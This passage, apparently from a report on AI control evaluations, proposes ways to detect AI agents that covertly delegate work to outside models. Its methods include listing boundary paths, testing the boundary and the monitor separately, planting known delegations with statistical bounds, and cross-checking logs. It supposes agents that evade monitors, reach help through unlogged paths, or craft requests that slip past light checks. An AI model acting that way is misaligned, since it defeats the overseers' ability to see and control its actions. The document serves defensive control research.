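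None of this guidance covers agents that delegate in secret, so the seven changes below are inferences from it and from the evidence on agents, not established practice.

### List the paths across the boundary

The threat model should list every path between the agent and the rest of the world, and assign each path one of four statuses: closed, checked before anything passes, recorded but not checked, or neither recorded nor checked. For the payments repair, the list would include the agent's tools, the connection to the model's provider, the service the tests download software packages from, files that earlier sessions left in the code, and text that an engineer pastes in.

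A claim about coverage means little without a list of what there was to cover, as the recount in *Governed MCP* showed. With a list, the red team also knows where to look. Random testing is a poor substitute because it may never expose a fault on a seldom-used path. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion tries. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but an adversary who knew about it would need only one attempt.

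The list should also include, for each path, whether the records capture a handover. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of agent logging, separates logs of communication between agents from logs of an agent's own calls to models and tools. Delegation handovers and messages between agents count as communication, but local calls alone do not.

No list of paths is certain to be complete. The Threat Modeling Manifesto recommends representing a system in several ways rather than searching for one perfect view, and refining the threat model continuously rather than delivering it once. For example, one engineer might list paths by tool and another by network connection, and the two could then compare their lists. They would have to repeat this whenever the company gives the agent a new tool.

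A threat model is also more useful when it lists what it leaves out. *Governed MCP* does this well. It treats the agent itself as the attacker and lists collusion between agents through shared memory as out of scope, because the gateway checks calls but does not inspect that memory. A company that wants to use the gateway against covert delegation can therefore see that it needs another defence for shared memory.

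### Count reachable help among the adversary's resources

A threat model for a control protocol should cover the adversary's resources and opportunity as well as its expertise, to use the terms of the Common Criteria. A threat model that treats the untrusted model's measured ability as the adversary's ability covers only expertise. The adversary's resources should include whatever the agent can reach through paths that are not closed: other models, saved work from earlier runs, spare computing power and people.

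This change limits the threat model as well as extending it. Carlini and colleagues warn that a defence needs reasonable constraints on the attacker. Restricting the agent to help it can reach through these three open paths meets that requirement, whereas allowing it any help in the world would not. If the agent can browse the web freely, testers should assume that it can consult the strongest publicly available model. If its only outside connection is to its own model, they can count only that model and the files in its environment.

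The red team should then work with the same resources as the attacker in the threat model. The Common Criteria gives an example of an inconsistent evaluation in which the threat model describes a very capable attacker but the evaluators do little or no vulnerability analysis. A control evaluation would be similarly inconsistent if its threat model allowed for outside help but its red team had none.

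Testers should also assume that the untrusted model can work out which paths the company logs, since documentation, error messages or earlier runs might reveal this. The company therefore shouldn't rely on keeping a permanently unlogged path secret. A fresh random choice of which runs get a second review is harder to predict.

### Test the boundary and the monitor separately

In a boundary test, the testers try a harmless action on every listed path and count how many attempts the system stops, how many it records, and how many it neither stops nor records. This measures what gets out and what the records show, whereas a monitor test, like the one with 100 patches, measures the monitor's judgement.

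A single combined figure doesn't distinguish harmful acts that the monitor misses from those that never reach it. Suppose that in one company all harmful acts reach the monitor, which catches 60% of them. In another, 60% reach the monitor, and it catches all of those. Both companies stop 60% of harmful acts in the test. A better trusted model could help the first company but not the second, which should instead spend its money on closing or recording the paths that bypass the monitor.

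This can make published results easy to misread. *Auditable Agents* reports on Aegis, a program that checks tool calls before they run. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly blocked 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It judged these calls well, but every call in the test went through Aegis, so the results give no information about calls that might bypass it.

Separate tests can miss faults that appear only when both parts run together. A log might contain every step of a run but reach the monitor in pieces, so the monitor never has the request and the resulting edit together. The red team should therefore also test the whole system from start to finish and report that result alongside the other two.

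### Treat a missing record as a finding

*Auditable Agents* allows three results when an auditor checks a record against a rule: the agent complied, the agent broke the rule, or the record doesn't contain enough information to decide. The third result occurs whenever the log has no field for a fact the rule depends on, however many events the log contains. For example, if a person must approve each use of an outside model but the log has no field for approvals, an auditor can't tell whether any use was approved.

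Two measurements help locate the gaps: the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and the share of necessary details that are kept for each recorded action. A log that notes a database query without its text or result scores well on the first and badly on the second.

Red teams should report undecided cases separately and never count them as passes. Suppose a team reviews 200 runs for covert delegation. It finds 4 cases, clears 180 runs, and lacks the records to judge the other 16. The rate is 2% if all 16 were clean and 10% if all 16 contained covert delegation, so the team should report a range from 2% to 10%. Even that range assumes the records for the 180 cleared runs are reliable.

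A count of zero needs the same care. When researchers find no side effects in a medical trial, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly they looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

A missing record is a finding about the system, not about the agent. A log that met Mishra and Sharad's requirements would leave fewer cases undecided, but the company would still have to decide what to do with the patch. The gateway in *Governed MCP* refuses every tool call while the model that judges them is unavailable. A company could likewise hold back any patch whose record has a gap. This is safer, but a fault in the logging software would then stop all repairs until someone fixed it.

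### Plant known delegations

A company can estimate how many covert delegations its records miss by planting harmless ones and checking how many reviewers find. Software engineers did something similar in the 1970s, when they secretly added known bugs to a program to estimate how many bugs testing had missed. A planted delegation is a real handover that the testers arrange. For example, the test software could have an agent send an invented date puzzle, with no company code in it, to a model on a server that the company controls. The testers keep a list of the planted delegations, and reviewers who don't have the list go through the ordinary records and report every delegation they can identify.

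If the reviewers find all of them, the miss rate is not necessarily zero. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, worked out what one can conclude from a small medical study in which no patient has a side effect, and the same calculation applies. Let m be the true chance that the records miss a planted delegation, and n the number of plants. If the plants are independent, the chance that the records catch all of them is

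(1 − m)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of m at which this chance falls to 5%. For 30 plants,

(1 − m)³⁰ = 0.05

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

The bound is therefore 9.5%. A common shortcut, 3 divided by n, gives 10%. If the true miss rate were higher than 9.5%, a perfect score would occur less than 5% of the time.

| Planted delegations, all caught | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
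| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Getting a low bound takes many trials, as the last row shows. A single miss also raises the upper bound substantially, to about 15% if the records catch 29 of 30.

The calculation assumes that the plants are independent and equally likely to be missed. Thirty copies of one request, sent over one path on one afternoon, are closer to one test than to 30 independent tests, so testers should spread the plants over different days, tasks and paths. They may then want a separate bound for each kind of path, which takes more plants. If 30 plants are divided equally among three kinds of path and all are caught, the upper bound on the miss rate is still 25.9% for each kind.

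The bound also applies only to delegations of the planted kind. Suppose that 80% of real covert delegations resemble the plants and that the records miss all the others. The overall miss rate could then be as high as

0.8 × 0.095 + 0.2 × 1 = 27.6%

Nobody can measure the 80% in this example, and an adversary would try to make it small. Testers can plant delegations only on paths they have thought of, so a perfect score is no evidence about other paths. A failure is more informative. If the records miss 12 of 30 harmless requests that nobody tried to disguise, the company knows its claim about its records is false and can act on that without statistics.

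### Compare independent records

The company should compare records of the same run kept by different systems. This gives it some chance of detecting a path that nobody listed.

| Record | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | Requests made through the agent's tools | Requests that bypass the tools |
| Network traffic | A connection that no transcript explains | The content of an encrypted request |
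| Bills from model providers | Use of the company's account that no run explains | Use of someone else's account |
| Processor and GPU use | Heavy work on the company's own machines | Work on outside machines |

ROME's developers identified the episodes behind the mining traffic in this way, by matching the times of firewall alerts with training records.

Comparing the records adds little unless they are independent. If two records each miss 20% of handovers, and their misses are unrelated, only 4% are missing from both. If they miss the same 20%, the second record adds nothing. The same provider may supply both the bill and the token counts in a transcript, so those two records may not be independent.

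Records can also disagree when nobody has hidden anything. Software between an agent and the computer can alter a command before it runs, so a transcript may accurately record what the agent requested but not what the machine did. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) studies this problem by replaying recorded commands, including 47,828 that two coding agents ran on Windows for six developers. The researchers classed 11,982 of these as exposed to such changes. They also had to allow for duplicates, because a resumed conversation copies its earlier calls into the new transcript. A company that didn't account for these copies might find dozens of requests in its transcripts with no matching network traffic and spend a day investigating them.

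Network records are available within seconds, but a bill may arrive weeks after the patch has gone live. A comparison made that late can still test the record claim, but it can't support the effect claim.

### Say which conclusions lapse

The Common Criteria requires developers to trace each security objective to the threats, policies or assumptions it addresses. A red team could similarly trace each of its conclusions to the claims it depends on. If a claim turns out to be false, the company can then withdraw the conclusions that depend on it and keep the others.

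If the payments company discovers that its provider answered some requests with a different model, the source claim has failed. The company should then withdraw any catch rate measured on the named model, along with any estimate that treats five versions of a step as draws from one model. It can keep its finding that the gateway blocks copies to the live server, because that test did not depend on which model wrote the command. If the company instead finds an unlogged connection to the internet, it can rely on much less of its evidence, because the agent may have had help that the red team did not account for, and the records may lack the decisive step.

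The statement should also say in advance what will happen if the claim fails, such as a return to human review of every patch. Otherwise, managers under pressure to release a product will be tempted to treat the failure as a detail.

### The payments repair before and after

The table applies the changes to the payments repair. The company, its paths and its results are invented.

| Part | Before | After |
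|---|---|---|
| Adversary's goal | Put a faulty month-end function into service | The same, or send the billing code outside the company |
| Knowledge | The task and the company's code | Also how the monitor works and which paths the company logs, but not which runs get a second review |
| Resources | The untrusted model alone | The untrusted model, and any model, file, service or person it can reach by an open path |
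| Paths | "The agent uses company tools" | 12 listed: 9 checked beforehand, 2 recorded only, and 1 neither (package downloads) |
| Assumptions | None stated | The list is complete, and the software that confines the agent works |
| Tests | 100 harmful patches with complete records | The same 100 patches, a harmless attempt on each of the 12 paths, and 30 planted delegations on the 11 recorded paths |
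| Missing records | Not reported | Reported as undecided, and the company holds the patch |
| Other evidence | None | Weekly comparison of transcripts with network traffic, bills and computing use |
| Result | "The protocol catches 80% of harmful patches" | The monitor flags 80 of 100 harmful patches when it has the complete record. The company records 11 of 12 paths. Reviewers found all 30 plants, so the miss rate for delegations of that kind is at most about 10%. |
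| When the result lapses | Not stated | If the agent reaches an outside model by an unrecorded path, the company withdraws the 80% figure and an engineer reviews every patch |

The monitor performs equally well in both columns. The second result is less impressive, but it shows the company what to fix first. Package downloads are the only path with neither a check nor a record, and the company could close it by keeping approved packages on its own server.

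### Costs, privacy and false alarms

Intercepting an agent's actions adds little delay. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to each tool call, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Storing and reading the records takes far more resources. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's real-time checks for policy violations once increased the computing needed to run a model by 23%. Anthropic reduced this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a thorough one only on the small share the light check flags. But an untrusted model could try to write requests that look harmless to the light check, so the red team should test the two stages together.

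Complete records also create a privacy problem. The log of a payments repair may contain customers' details, employees' messages and the billing code itself, which makes the log another target for theft. Srikumar and Nguyen want designers to decide from the start what a log contains, who can read it and how long the company keeps it. Shi and DiFranzo add that developers, auditors and affected customers need different evidence, and suggest giving each group its own view of the same underlying record. This reduces exposure without deleting anything. Deletion protects privacy better, but nobody can use a deleted record to settle a later question about the run.

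False alarms may be the largest burden in daily work, because nearly all delegation is legitimate. Suppose a company's agents delegate 10,000 times a month and 10 of those delegations are covert. A detector that catches 90% of the covert ones and wrongly flags 1.2% of the rest, which was Aegis's rate on harmless tool calls, would raise about 129 alarms, of which 9 would be correct. Reviewers who find nothing wrong in 93% of cases are likely to become careless. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, computer security analysts receive thousands of alerts a day, and 71% of analysts report burnout. The company can reduce the number of alarms by having agents declare permitted delegations in advance and raising an alarm only when the records show an undeclared one.

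A narrower scope also saves money. *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, proposes modelling attack and defence for selected data instead of a whole system. The payments company could begin with the billing code and list only the paths by which that code could leave. This would not protect the other systems the agent can reach, but a small company might finish it in a week.

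### When to close the boundary instead

Some people would put all the effort into sandboxing and limiting what agents can do. They see little point in building better records of outside help if the company could make such help impossible. Srikumar and Nguyen reply that these constraints work only for predictable failures, and that monitoring exists for the others.

For covert delegation, the reply is only partly convincing. Sealing an environment requires people to predict only what the agent can reach, not what it will try. Monitoring requires much the same prediction, because people are unlikely to log a path they haven't thought of. Closing a path also removes the need to judge what passes along it, creates no private records and raises few alarms. The reply is stronger when people wrongly believe a path is closed, because network records kept by a separate system can expose the mistake,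 as they did in several of the incidents with test environments.

Shostack lists four responses to a risk: mitigate, eliminate, accept or transfer it. Closing a path eliminates the risk of covert delegation through it, while recording and comparison mitigate the risk on paths that have to stay open. A company can therefore choose different responses for different paths.

Closing off outside access is better when the task needs little of it and the harm would be hard to reverse, as with the payments repair. Recording outside contact is better when the work depends on it. An agent that compares suppliers' prices has to visit their websites, and if it quietly asks another model to summarise a page, the worst likely result is a bad recommendation that a buyer can ignore. Neither measure is enough for work that needs open access and could also do permanent harm. The company could split such a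 job between one agent that does the research without access to secrets and another that works on the code in a sealed environment.

A company that closes its boundary can skip most of the logging but still needs the tests. It can use the same 30 planted requests, but each should now fail to get out. If all 30 fail, the upper bound on the share that would escape is again about 10%, and it again applies only to requests like the planted ones.
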